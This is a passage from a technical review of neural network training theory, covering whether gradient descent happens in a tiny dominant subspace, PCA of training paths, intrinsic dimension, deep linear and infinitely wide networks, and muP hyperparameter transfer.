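| Hidden neurons | Every group of four is a ticket | Each neuron is a ticket | Only separate groups are tickets |
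|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 72% | 88% |
| 6 | 21% | 53% | 85% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 37% | 83% |

The measured failure rates fell between the predictions of the two milder versions. A lottery could therefore still describe the results, but not the one in the quotations, which attributes success entirely to the enormous number of overlapping subnetworks. The measurements only go up to seven neurons, and within that range the failure rate may be falling more slowly than an exponential. If that continues at larger widths, it would count against both milder versions as well.

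## Whether training happens in a few directions

Large networks seem to train well because so many directions lead downhill from a bad spot. This doesn't tell us how many of those directions training uses. If it used only ten or so, people could follow a network's learning by tracking ten numbers, and could train networks with far less computation by ignoring the other directions. An accurate measurement from 2018 seemed to show that training does use so few, but that conclusion failed when somebody tested it by changing the training process.

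### The gradient and the dominant subspace

In a network that sorts inputs into $k$ classes, the loss usually curves far more along about $k$ of the Hessian's eigenvectors than along the rest, most of which have almost no curvature. Researchers call the $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by the sharply curved directions the dominant subspace, and everything at right angles to it the bulk.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient $g$ lies in the dominant subspace:

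$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\|g_{\text{top}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

Here $g_{\text{top}}$ is the part of the gradient inside the subspace. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and learned to classify MNIST digits. With about 90,000 weights and ten classes, a random direction would have about 0.01% of its squared length in the dominant subspace. The gradient's share started small but soon rose to nearly 100%. The same thing happened in two networks trained on CIFAR-10 photos.

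They also found that the dominant subspace changes slowly. After about 100 steps of training, the ten most curved directions spanned much the same space for a long time, while the space spanned by the next ten soon changed.

These two findings suggested that learning is low-dimensional. A small step $-\eta g$ changes the loss by about $-\eta\|g\|^2$. If nearly all of $\|g\|^2$ comes from the dominant subspace, a step that uses only $g_{\text{top}}$ should lower the loss nearly as much. If the subspace also hardly moves, the same argument applies at the next step, and all of training would take place in a slowly rotating ten-dimensional subspace. Gur-Ari and colleagues stated this cautiously and noted that the argument assumes the loss is nearly linear over each step.

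They also built a toy model, a two-class classifier trained on data in which all the examples of a class sit at almost the same point. The simplest version has $2d$ weights, and its loss is exactly flat along $2d-2$ directions. The gradient has no component along a flat direction, so learning in this model happens entirely in the other two, which form the dominant subspace.

### Removing the dominant directions

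Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the claim by training networks inside the dominant subspace. Their measure of alignment is the square root of the one above:

$$\chi_k = \frac{\|P_k\, g\|}{\|g\|}$$

where $P_k$ projects onto the dominant subspace. A $\chi_k$ of 0.95 therefore means that about 90% of the gradient's squared length lies there.

The experiments used three small classifiers trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples, here 50. A fully connected network learned from 5,000 MNIST digits and a convolutional network from 5,000 CIFAR-10 photos. A two-layer transformer, the kind of network behind language models, learned to classify 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The dominant subspace had ten dimensions for the digits and photos and two for the reviews.

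The experiments changed the updates once a running average of $\chi_k$ passed 0.95. Dom-SGD kept only the part of each step that lay in the dominant subspace, while Bulk-SGD removed that part and kept the rest. Dom-SGD recomputed the subspace at every step, so an outdated subspace can't explain its results.

With Dom-SGD, the loss stopped falling and in long runs rose slowly, although by the one-step argument Dom-SGD should have worked almost as well as ordinary SGD. Bulk-SGD lowered the loss as well as ordinary SGD did, even though it threw away most of every step. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when the photo classifier was about 53% accurate on its training data and the review classifier about 69%. Dom-SGD also failed with a different loss function and with two standard image architectures. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports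 a similar result for a method in which several machines train separate copies of a network and regularly average them.

Song and colleagues then looked for the cause of the alignment. When they switched the digit classifier from random batches to the full training set, $\chi_k$ dropped almost at once from near 1 to near 0, and when they switched the other way, it jumped back up. Yet two runs from the same starting weights, one with random batches and one with the full set, stayed close together in parameter space, even though the gradient lay almost wholly inside the dominant subspace in the first run and almost wholly outside it in the second. This means $\chi_k$ can't be a measure of where the path goes.

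### A valley with two variables

A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Song and colleagues use the loss

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1000x^2 + y^2\right)$$

and two batches, whose losses are $L + 100xy$ and $L - 100xy$. The two average to $L$, so the terms in $xy$ act as noise. The surface is a narrow valley whose floor runs along the $y$-axis and slopes gently down to the minimum at (0, 0). The walls rise in the $x$ direction, where the curvature is 1,000 times larger, so the dominant subspace is the $x$-axis.

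Take a network at (0.01, 0.5), just off the valley floor. The gradient of $L$ is $(1000x,\, y) = (10,\, 0.5)$, and the alignment is

$$\chi_1 = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.999$$

So 99.9% of the gradient's length points along $x$, although the network has 50 times further to go along $y$.

With full-batch training and their step size of 0.0001, each step multiplies $x$ by 0.9 and $y$ by 0.9999. After 100 steps from a start at (1, 1), $x$ has shrunk to about 0.00003 while $y$ is still 0.99. The gradient now points almost entirely along $y$, and $\chi_1$ is about 0.03. Halving $y$ takes nearly 7,000 steps, so almost all of training is slow movement along the valley floor.

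Random batches keep pushing the network off the floor. From (0.01, 0.5), a step on one batch takes $x$ to 0.004, and a step on the other takes it to 0.014. The part of the loss that comes from $x$ is $500x^2$, which goes from 0.05 to either 0.008 or 0.098, an average of 0.053. So training makes no progress on average along the direction that holds 99.9% of the gradient, because each batch undoes the progress from earlier ones. Along $y$, each step shrinks the distance by an average of 0.01%, and these gains add up.

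The one-step argument fails here because it leaves out curvature. If $g_b$ is the gradient on the batch, the average change in the loss over a step of SGD is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] = -\eta\,\|g\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[g_b^\top H g_b\right]$$

At (0.01, 0.5) the first term is −0.010 and the second is +0.013. The second term comes almost entirely from the $x$ direction, where a curvature of 1,000 multiplies the noise.

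Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) worked out the general case for quadratic losses in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*. When the dominant curvatures are large enough compared with the others, there is a range of step sizes for which updates inside the dominant subspace raise the expected loss and updates in the bulk lower it. For the two-variable example at (0.01, 0.5), this range is about 0.00008 to 0.4, which includes the step size of 0.0001.

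A toy model explains why a projection misled people. Projecting the gradient onto the dominant subspace keeps nearly all of its length but loses the only part that accumulates. But a toy model had also supported the original claim. Gur-Ari and colleagues' classifier and the two-variable valley both reproduce the alignment, but they differ in whether there is anything to learn in the bulk. Training with the dominant part of the gradient removed settled that question, which matching the alignment more closely wouldn't have done.

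The valley explains the failure of Dom-SGD better than the success of Bulk-SGD. After a switch to bulk-only updates at (0.01, 0.5), $x$ would stay at 0.01, so 0.05 of the original loss of 0.175 would never go away. Ordinary SGD can remove that loss because its noise in $x$ shrinks along with $y$. Bulk-only updates did no comparable harm to the real networks during the experiments.

The alignment can also arise without noise, in full-batch training with large steps. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the valley floor by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$ the network overshoots further each time. In practice, the largest curvature often rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. Song and colleagues trained the digit classifier with a step size of 0.1. The largest curvature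 settled near $2/\eta = 20$, the network bounced between the valley walls, and $\chi_k$ rose to nearly 1. Dom-only updates again failed, and bulk-only updates worked about as well as full ones.

### What the sharp directions are good for

If the dominant part of each step does nothing to lower the loss, removing it seems natural. *DOME* (2025) describes the sharp directions as a "nuisance subspace" and says training can work with less influence from them.

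Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, tried bulk-only updates as a training method. With small steps, a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photos with the ten sharpest directions removed from its updates reached a test accuracy of about 42.3%, against 42.0% for ordinary SGD. With larger steps, training often diverged. Under ordinary SGD the largest curvatures rose and then levelled off, but under bulk-only updates they kept rising until the steps were too large for stable training. Song and colleagues' earlier results hinted at this, since their Dom-SGD runs reduced the sharpest curvature while their Bulk-SGD runs increased it.

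The dominant part of the update seems to keep the network in a region where the rest of the update can work. It also reduces the loss at the very beginning of training. When Zakarin and Singh switched to dominant-only updates after 30 steps, the loss kept falling until about step 50.

They then gave the two parts separate step sizes. Settings that favoured the bulk reached lower training loss, but settings that gave relatively more weight to the dominant part reached the best accuracy on new images. The accuracy result is less certain because the networks and datasets were small, and some settings that favoured the bulk were almost as accurate.

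Popular training methods already take different effective step sizes in the bulk and the dominant subspace. Song and colleagues measured these for the film-review classifier. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 has an effective step size of 0.01 in both. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, raised the average to 0.083 in the bulk and lowered it to 0.007 in the dominant subspace. This makes sense in a valley, because steps between the walls cancel and steps along the floor add up.

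### Smooth curves from a random walk

Another way to look for a few important directions is to save a network's weights many times during training and run PCA on them. The first two components often hold most of the variance, and the path looks like a smooth curve, which makes training seem like movement through a simple landscape towards a solution.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, asked what PCA would show if there were no goal. They analysed a random walk, in which every step goes in a new random direction. When the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps, and there are many steps, the share of the variance in component $k$ is

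$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first principal component accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. A walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. Yet such a walk is about as high-dimensional as a path of that length can be, because its steps are almost perpendicular to each other and span 1,000 dimensions.

PCA finds structure because the points are positions, and each position is the sum of all the steps before it. Points close together in time are therefore close together in space, and the largest contrast in the data is between early and late. The first component picks this up. The second separates the middle of the walk from its two ends. In general, the position along component $k$ after $t$ of $n$ steps is proportional to

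$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

Plotting one component against another gives a smooth curve called a Lissajous figure, which shows none of the walk's randomness. For the first two components, the curve is a parabola, since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. (They first projected the weights onto 30,000 random dimensions, because PCA on all of them was impractical.) In the middle of training, the plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component held more variance than it would in a random walk, especially towards the end. A steady drift in one direction would have that effect. The network did learn, so its path wasn't aimless, but only the extra variance is evidence that the path had a direction,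 since a random walk produces the same smooth curve.

A long random walk would have 89% of its variance in its first five principal components, so a similar figure for a training run is weak evidence that training follows a low-dimensional path. Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, took such a figure as support for a low-dimensional path. They saved the weights of ResNet8, a small image classifier, after each of the first 30 passes through CIFAR-10, and found that five components held over 90% of the variance.

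PCA of a training path and the top Hessian eigenvectors also give very different directions, although people have used both to argue that training is low-dimensional. In the two-variable valley, the dominant Hessian direction is $x$, but Song and colleagues point out that PCA of the path would find a direction close to $y$. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein expect the same in general, because a random walk in a bowl with unequal curvatures spreads furthest along the flattest directions, which then come to dominate the PCA.

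### Subspaces in which training works

Li, Tan and colleagues had better evidence than the variance that training happens in a few directions. They retrained ResNet8 from the same starting weights, changing the weights only within the first 15 PCA dimensions. It reached 85.2% accuracy on test images, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training of all 78,330 weights. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' result, because the 15 dimensions came from the training path and not from the Hessian.

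It does show that a good solution lies in a very small subspace, but that subspace was found by first training the network in the full space. Once training is over, even one dimension is enough to contain the solution, because it lies on Goodfellow and colleagues' straight line from the starting weights to the final weights. The ResNet8 result is somewhat stronger, because the run restricted to the subspace soon did better than the network had at the end of the 30 passes.

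Random subspaces avoid the problem of hindsight. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, fixed a random start $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $P$ with $d$ columns, and trained only the $d$ numbers in $z$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

A digit classifier with 199,210 weights needed only about 750 random dimensions to reach 90% of its normal accuracy. Those dimensions contain an average of 0.4% of the squared length of any given direction, so they can't include much of the dominant subspace or of any other special set of directions.

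They attribute this to the abundance of solutions. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, and the only requirement is that the first group adds up to 1, the second to 2 and so on. These ten constraints leave a flat 990-dimensional set of solutions, and a random ten-dimensional slice will almost certainly hit it. In the same way, a random line in a room will hit the plane of a wall if extended far enough, but will almost certainly miss another line. When they varied the width and depth of the digit classifier, the number of weights changed by a factor of 24 but the number of random dimensions needed changed by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added more solutions.

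"Low-dimensional" means something different here, because 750 is roughly the number of constraints the weights have to satisfy and doesn't measure how many directions ordinary training moves in. The number also depends on the 90% threshold, and matching a well-tuned network completely can take nearly as many dimensions as there are weights. On harder tasks, random subspaces do much worse than directions taken from a training path. In Li, Tan and colleagues' comparison, ResNet8 reached only 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 7,982 fixed random dimensions. At the other extreme, *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that networks of 480 weights, trained to solve equations from physics, reached their usual loss in ten random dimensions.

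The starting point matters too. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the number of random dimensions needed on a quadratic loss, using the curvatures and the distance and direction from the starting point to the solution. In the two-variable valley, a start one unit from the minimum has a loss of 0.5 if it lies along $y$ and 500 if it lies along $x$, but a predictor based only on distance would treat the two starts alike.

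Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, trained a digit classifier with 4,810 weights and calculated how a small change to each starting weight would alter every final weight. The table of these effects is called the training Jacobian. Training preserved small changes to the starting weights almost exactly along about 3,000 directions, magnified them along several hundred, and shrank them along several hundred more.

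When Belrose and Scherlis restricted training to directions in which it shrinks changes, about 300 directions were enough. They needed about 1,000 of the directions in which training magnifies changes. Training failed when restricted to the directions it leaves untouched, and worked only once the set had grown to about 4,000 and included many directions that training does affect. Belrose and Scherlis call the untouched directions the bulk, but Song and colleagues use that name for the directions where learning happens.

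In the two-variable valley, training shrinks a change along $x$ and a change along $y$, so the Jacobian would count both directions as active. This describes the valley more fairly than calling it one-dimensional, and it gives a much larger number for the real network. Training acted on more than a third of the directions in parameter space, which is a reduction but not a tiny subspace. The network also had to be very small, because the number of entries in the full Jacobian is the square of the number of weights.

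### Optimizers that follow a moving subspace

Some methods for training language models still rely on the idea that gradients tend to stay in a low-dimensional subspace. The standard optimizer, Adam, stores two running averages for every weight, which takes up a lot of memory. For each matrix of weights, GaLore finds a limited number of directions, often 128, that hold most of the gradient. It saves memory by running Adam only in those directions, and it finds new ones every 50 to 200 steps. *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training* (2025) cites Gur-Ari and colleagues among the evidence that gradients behave this way.

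If that premise holds, the 128 directions should drift slowly between refreshes. In *No Subspace to Track*, Thomas (2026) measured a change of 0.74 across one refresh in a language model with 160 million weights, on a scale where 0 means the same directions and 1 means none in common. Thomas then split a single batch in half and computed the directions from each half, with no training in between, and the two sets differed by 0.73. Nearly all the apparent movement was therefore sampling error, and only about 39 of the 128 directions could be reproduced from one half-batch to the other.

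The same test gave similar results in ten language models from several families. In the Pythia family, the number of reproducible directions fell from about 50 in a model with 70 million weights to about 21 in one with 6.9 billion. Up to about 20 directions hold half of the gradient's squared length, which fits what Gur-Ari and colleagues saw. The rest is spread thinly and evenly over the other directions, and a cutoff at 128 directions falls in the middle of this spread. Averaging over more data shrank this part only with the fourth root of the number of gradients averaged. Pure noise would shrink with the square root, so most of this part is real signal.

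GaLore works anyway. Thomas's explanation is that almost any set of 128 directions that includes the strongest few will capture about the same share of the gradient. GaLore captured roughly 70% of the gradient's squared length throughout training. However, each refresh disrupts Adam, whose stored averages refer to directions GaLore no longer uses. An existing method, LDAdam, converts those averages to the new directions and corrects for what the projection leaves out. In a model with a billion weights, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 22.1 to 18.7.

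The share of the gradient captured is a doubtful explanation on its own, since Dom-SGD captured about 90% and learned nothing. GaLore keeps far more directions than Dom-SGD and replaces most of them at every refresh, so over time it may reach much of the space that a fixed subspace would miss. Work on random subspaces provides some evidence for this. *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases* (2020) describes a version that draws new random directions at every step. In a comparison by Li, Tan and colleagues, that version raised ResNet8's accuracy from 58% to 70% with the same 7,982 dimensions. It also treated different parts of the network separately, so the new directions may not explain the whole gain.

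## Linear and infinitely wide networks as models of real ones

The two-variable valley has no inputs or layers, so it can show why a gradient points in a poor direction but not how a network learns a task. Two other simplified models keep more of the network and can still be solved exactly. The deep linear network is a toy model that keeps the layers but removes the nonlinear step between them. The infinitely wide network is a limit that keeps the nonlinear step and lets the number of neurons in each layer grow to infinity. In the best-known form of this limit, the internal features don't change during training, while in a deep linear network started from small weights, they grow from almost nothing.

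### A network with two weights

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another. The product of several matrices is another matrix, so extra layers don't let the network represent anything new, but they change how it trains because the loss depends on products of weights. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives formulas for the whole course of training.

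The smallest case has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and turns an input $x$ into $abx$. Suppose the right answer is $sx$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$, and gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

Only the product $u = ab$ matters for the output. Multiplying the first equation by $b$ and the second by $a$, then adding, gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-u)$$

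The same two equations show that $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. If both weights start tiny, this difference is tiny too, so by the time the weights have grown they must be nearly equal in size. With $a = b$, the sum $a^2+b^2$ is $2u$, and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

The solution is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because $u$ is small, fast in the middle, and slow again at the end because little error remains. Starting from $u_0$, the product reaches half its final value at

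$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

For a full linear network, Saxe and colleagues split the relation between inputs and outputs into components. Each component pairs one input pattern with one output pattern and has its own strength $s$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the components, each component independently follows its own copy of the equation. Small random starting weights don't line up this way, but in simulations the formula was still a good approximation.

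If two components of strengths 3 and 1 both start at 0.001, the stronger reaches half its final value at time 1.33 and the weaker at 3.45.

| Time | Component of strength 3 | Component of strength 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

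The loss falls by 3.2 between times 1 and 1.5, and by less than 0.4 between times 1.5 and 2. The network appears to learn one thing, pause, and then learn another, although nothing in the equation is discontinuous.

Smaller starting weights make the pauses longer. The weaker component takes 2.2 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of its final value wherever it starts, but it reaches the halfway point at 3.45 if it starts at a thousandth and at 6.91 if it starts at a millionth. Relative to the total training time, the step gets steeper as the starting weights shrink, and it becomes a true jump only in the limit of zero. So this model has a quantity to take to a limit, as a phase transition requires, but that quantity is the size of the starting weights rather than the size of the network.

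The waits occur because the network is slow to escape saddle points, the obstacle that Dauphin and colleagues worried about, even though this landscape has no bad local minima. The first saddle is at $a = b = 0$, where the curvature is $-s$ along the direction in which both weights grow together, so stronger components escape sooner. Once the network has learned the strong component, it is close to another saddle, where the weak component is still at zero, so there is a second wait.

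### Which networks learn in steps

Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with the nonlinear, S-shaped function tanh on the same data as a linear one. The data described 32 items arranged in a family tree, so the strongest components separated the broadest groups. The nonlinear network learned the components in the same order as the linear network and along similar curves. Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

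Later work has partly extended the result. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of this saddle-to-saddle learning for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular training data. Whether deeper networks learn this way throughout training is still an open question. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers have also proposed saddle-to-saddle learning as the reason many architectures learn simple functions before complicated ones. The review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that deep linear networks are good models of some kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabeled data.

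The steps depend on small starting weights. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), greater depth, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time. A network that learns this way can still have a smooth loss curve, because the steps overlap when a task has thousands of components with closely spaced strengths.

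### When the weights hardly move

The two-weight network can also learn in a completely different way. Start it at $a = 10$ and $b = 0$, with a target of $s = 1$. To reach the target, $b$ has to rise only to 0.1, while $a$ moves from 10 to 10.0005. The factor $a^2+b^2$ stays at about 100 throughout, so the equation for the product becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx 100\,(s-u)$$

The error starts shrinking immediately, without the initial plateau of an S-curve. It shrinks at the same rate for every component, so the network no longer learns strong components first. Researchers call this lazy learning because the weights change so little. They use the term rich learning when the weights start small and balanced and change completely.

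In a lazy network, training is nearly linear in the weights. If $\theta_0$ holds the starting weights, the output after a small change is close to

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The output can still depend on the input $x$ in a complicated way, because the gradient does. But training now resembles ordinary linear regression, with the gradient's entries as fixed features of each input. All that matters is how these features overlap between inputs, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this:

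$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

When $K(x,x')$ is large, a training step on $x'$ strongly changes the output on $x$. For the two-weight network with an input of 1, the kernel is $a^2+b^2$. Training hardly changes it with the lopsided start, but increases it from 0.002 to $2s$ with the balanced start.

With squared error and a fixed kernel, the errors $e$ on the training examples obey $de/dt = -Ke$. Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the error shrinks as $\exp(-\lambda t)$. We can therefore calculate the entire course of training in advance from the network's random starting weights.

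Wide networks become lazy because small changes to many weights add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a layer's output is the sum of $n$ neurons' outputs divided by $\sqrt{n}$, the usual way to keep the total from growing with the width. If every output weight shifts by $\delta$ in a helpful direction, the total changes by about $n\delta/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}\,\delta$. Changing the output by 1 then takes shifts of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. As $n$ goes to infinity, the shifts go to zero, but the network still learns. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that the kernel stays constant in this limit.

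### What fixed features cost

Simon and colleagues list among the NTK's successes that it accurately predicts a linearised network's error on new data, for any target function, once the structure of the input data is known. The kernel also relates a network's architecture to the functions it learns easily. Linearised models reproduce double descent, in which the error on new data rises and then falls again as a network grows.

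In the lazy picture, the network's internal features stay as they were at random initialization. A hidden neuron that responded to a random mixture of pixels before training responds to almost the same mixture afterwards. Suppose each input consists of 100 numbers, and the right answer is the cube of the input's position along one unknown direction. A method with fixed features that favours no direction has to treat this as a general cubic function, which has 171,700 separate cubic terms, and it needs training examples on roughly that scale. A network that can turn its neurons towards the right direction has to find only 100 numbers. Finding them may take far more than 100 examples, but theorists have proved that such networks can outperform kernel methods with less data. The lazy picture therefore overestimates how much data a network needs.

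Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, measured the difference using a random network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons as the target. A fixed-feature model with 33,750 random features, about three times as many as the target had weights, still made larger errors than the best possible network of the target's size. The comparison favours the network, because it had exactly the same form as the target. But *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about networks used in practice, which often operate far from the lazy limit.

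Features can change even in an infinitely wide network if the layer's total is divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. The same shift $\delta$ in every weight then changes the output by only $\delta$, so each weight has to move by about 1, however many neurons there are, and the features change as well. This is called the rich regime. It has its own infinite-width limit, in which theorists track how the distribution of neurons changes instead of tracking each neuron.

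Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that the same small network can learn in a lazy or a rich regime. Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 neurons learning to copy a three-neuron teacher network, changing only a number that multiplies the network's output. With a multiplier of 0.1, learning was rich, and the neurons grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, learning was lazy, and the neurons barely moved, although the loss still fell. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that a network has learned useful features. Simon and colleagues compare lazy learning to a metal bar that springs back after a light push, and rich learning to a bar whose internal structure changes under a heavy one. Some researchers explain grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data, as a late move from lazy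 to rich learning.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The best-known practical use of these limits concerns hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate. People usually choose a learning rate by trying several, which takes far too much compute for the largest models. Trying them on a narrow network takes little compute, but its best learning rate is usually wrong for a wide one.

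Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain why with a linear network. It has one input, $n$ hidden neurons and one output, with input weights $U$ and output weights $V$. In the standard setup, each entry of $U$ has a typical size of 1 and each entry of $V$ a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes $V$ to $V + \theta U$ and $U$ to $U + \theta V$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. The network multiplies its input by $V \cdot U$, which becomes

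$$V\cdot U + \theta\,(U\cdot U) + \theta\,(V\cdot V) + \theta^2\,(U\cdot V)$$

Here $U\cdot U$ is about $n$ and $V\cdot V$ is about 1, so the step changes the output by about $\theta n$, and doubling the width doubles the change. Dividing the learning rate by $n$ fixes this, but it also reduces the term that comes from changing $U$ to about $\theta/n$, so the first layer of a wide network would hardly learn. The lopsided two-weight network has the same imbalance, with one large weight and one small one.

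In this example, the maximal update parameterization, or μP, starts the entries of $V$ at size $1/n$ and uses a learning rate proportional to $1/n$ for $V$ and to $n$ for $U$. Both layers then change the output by about $\theta$ at any width. The wide network stays in the rich regime, and a learning rate that works for a narrow network should also work for a wide one.

Yang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. In the standard setup, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. They then tried 256 combinations of settings on a language model with 13 million weights and used the best one to train BERT-large, which has 350 million. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned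 baseline. When they copied settings from the small model to the large one in the standard setup, training diverged.

The largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. Tuning its settings on a model with 40 million weights took 7% as much compute as the main training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. The rerun also used a different form of attention by mistake and lower numerical precision, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the settings. Still, the test showed that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work. Not all settings carry over, and Yang and colleagues exclude those that control overfitting, which depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Their evidence for carrying settings across different depths is only experimental.

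### Why a narrow network is wide enough

The method's success is puzzling because a narrow network must be close enough to the infinite limit to have the right learning rate, but if it were close in every respect, there would be no reason to train the wide one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that the best learning rate converges to a constant as the width grows. The proof is for linear networks, and convergence alone doesn't guarantee that a width of 256 is enough.

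In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) worked out how quickly the best learning rate must converge as width grows for tuning on a smaller network to be worthwhile. Suppose that at width $n$ the best achievable loss is within about $n^{-\alpha}$ of its limit, and the best learning rate is within about $n^{-\beta}$ of its limit. Near the best learning rate, the loss rises with the square of the error in the rate, so using the best rate from width $n$ on a larger network adds about $n^{-2\beta}$ to the loss. Transferring the rate is better than tuning the large network directly if $2\beta > \alpha$. This condition doesn't always hold, even under μP. In one of their artificial tasks, the best learning rate stayed the same up to a width of 8,192 and then shifted abruptly, so tuning on narrower networks gave the wrong rate.

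They suggest that real training usually avoids this because a few directions in each weight matrix account for most of the drop in loss. In language models of several widths, they first averaged the path of training to remove the bouncing that Song and colleagues had found in the sharpest directions. The few directions that then lowered the loss most contributed nearly the same amount at every width, while the remaining directions contributed more in wider networks. On this account, the few main directions determine the learning rate, and the remaining ones explain why wider networks are better. The pattern was much weaker with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads progress over many directions.

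*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found a more serious gap between the theory and its success. The μP rule assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs, while the existing weights are nearly perpendicular to them, with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{C}$ for $C$ inputs. Relative to its size, an update should then affect the layer's output about $\sqrt{C}$ times as much as the existing weights do, so wider layers should get relatively smaller updates. In Llama-type language models, this held only briefly at the start of training. Updates soon had about the same effect for their size as the existing weights, at every width.

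Batch size is a large part of the reason. Each update adds up contributions from every token (a word or piece of a word) in the batch. For any one token, the other contributions point in nearly random directions, but with $B$ tokens and a network of width $C$, their combined interference is about $\sqrt{B/C}$ times the token's own contribution. Kosson and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens, so at a width of 2,048 this simplified estimate gives a ratio of about 23. In real training the batch is larger than the width, but the infinite-width limit assumes a width far larger than the batch, so the interference vanishes.

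Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, keeps the learning rate stable later in training. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a decay setting $\lambda$, the relative size of the updates settles at a value proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. The version of weight decay that works with μP multiplies $\lambda$ by the factor by which μP divides $\eta$, so the product stays constant and updates settle at the same relative size in wide and narrow networks. This cancels the μP rule, whose remaining effect is to make early updates smaller, much like the common practice of warming up the learning rate. When Kosson and colleagues dropped the rule and used a stronger, exponential warm-up instead, learning rates again carried over well, though high ones were slightly less stable.

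### Whether the limit was needed

Sceptics of deep learning theory argue that μP is weak evidence that the theory is useful. They say a laboratory could find the scaling rule by training networks of several widths and fitting a curve, or could derive it from a simple model without the difficult mathematics of infinitely wide networks.

The objection is largely right about toy models. The linear network above gives the essential scaling in a few lines, and Yang and colleagues use it themselves to explain the rule. But a toy model is also theory, and the infinite-width analysis adds a broader result. Among all the ways of scaling a network with its width, it divides those where training neither diverges nor stalls into ones that keep the features fixed and ones that let them change.

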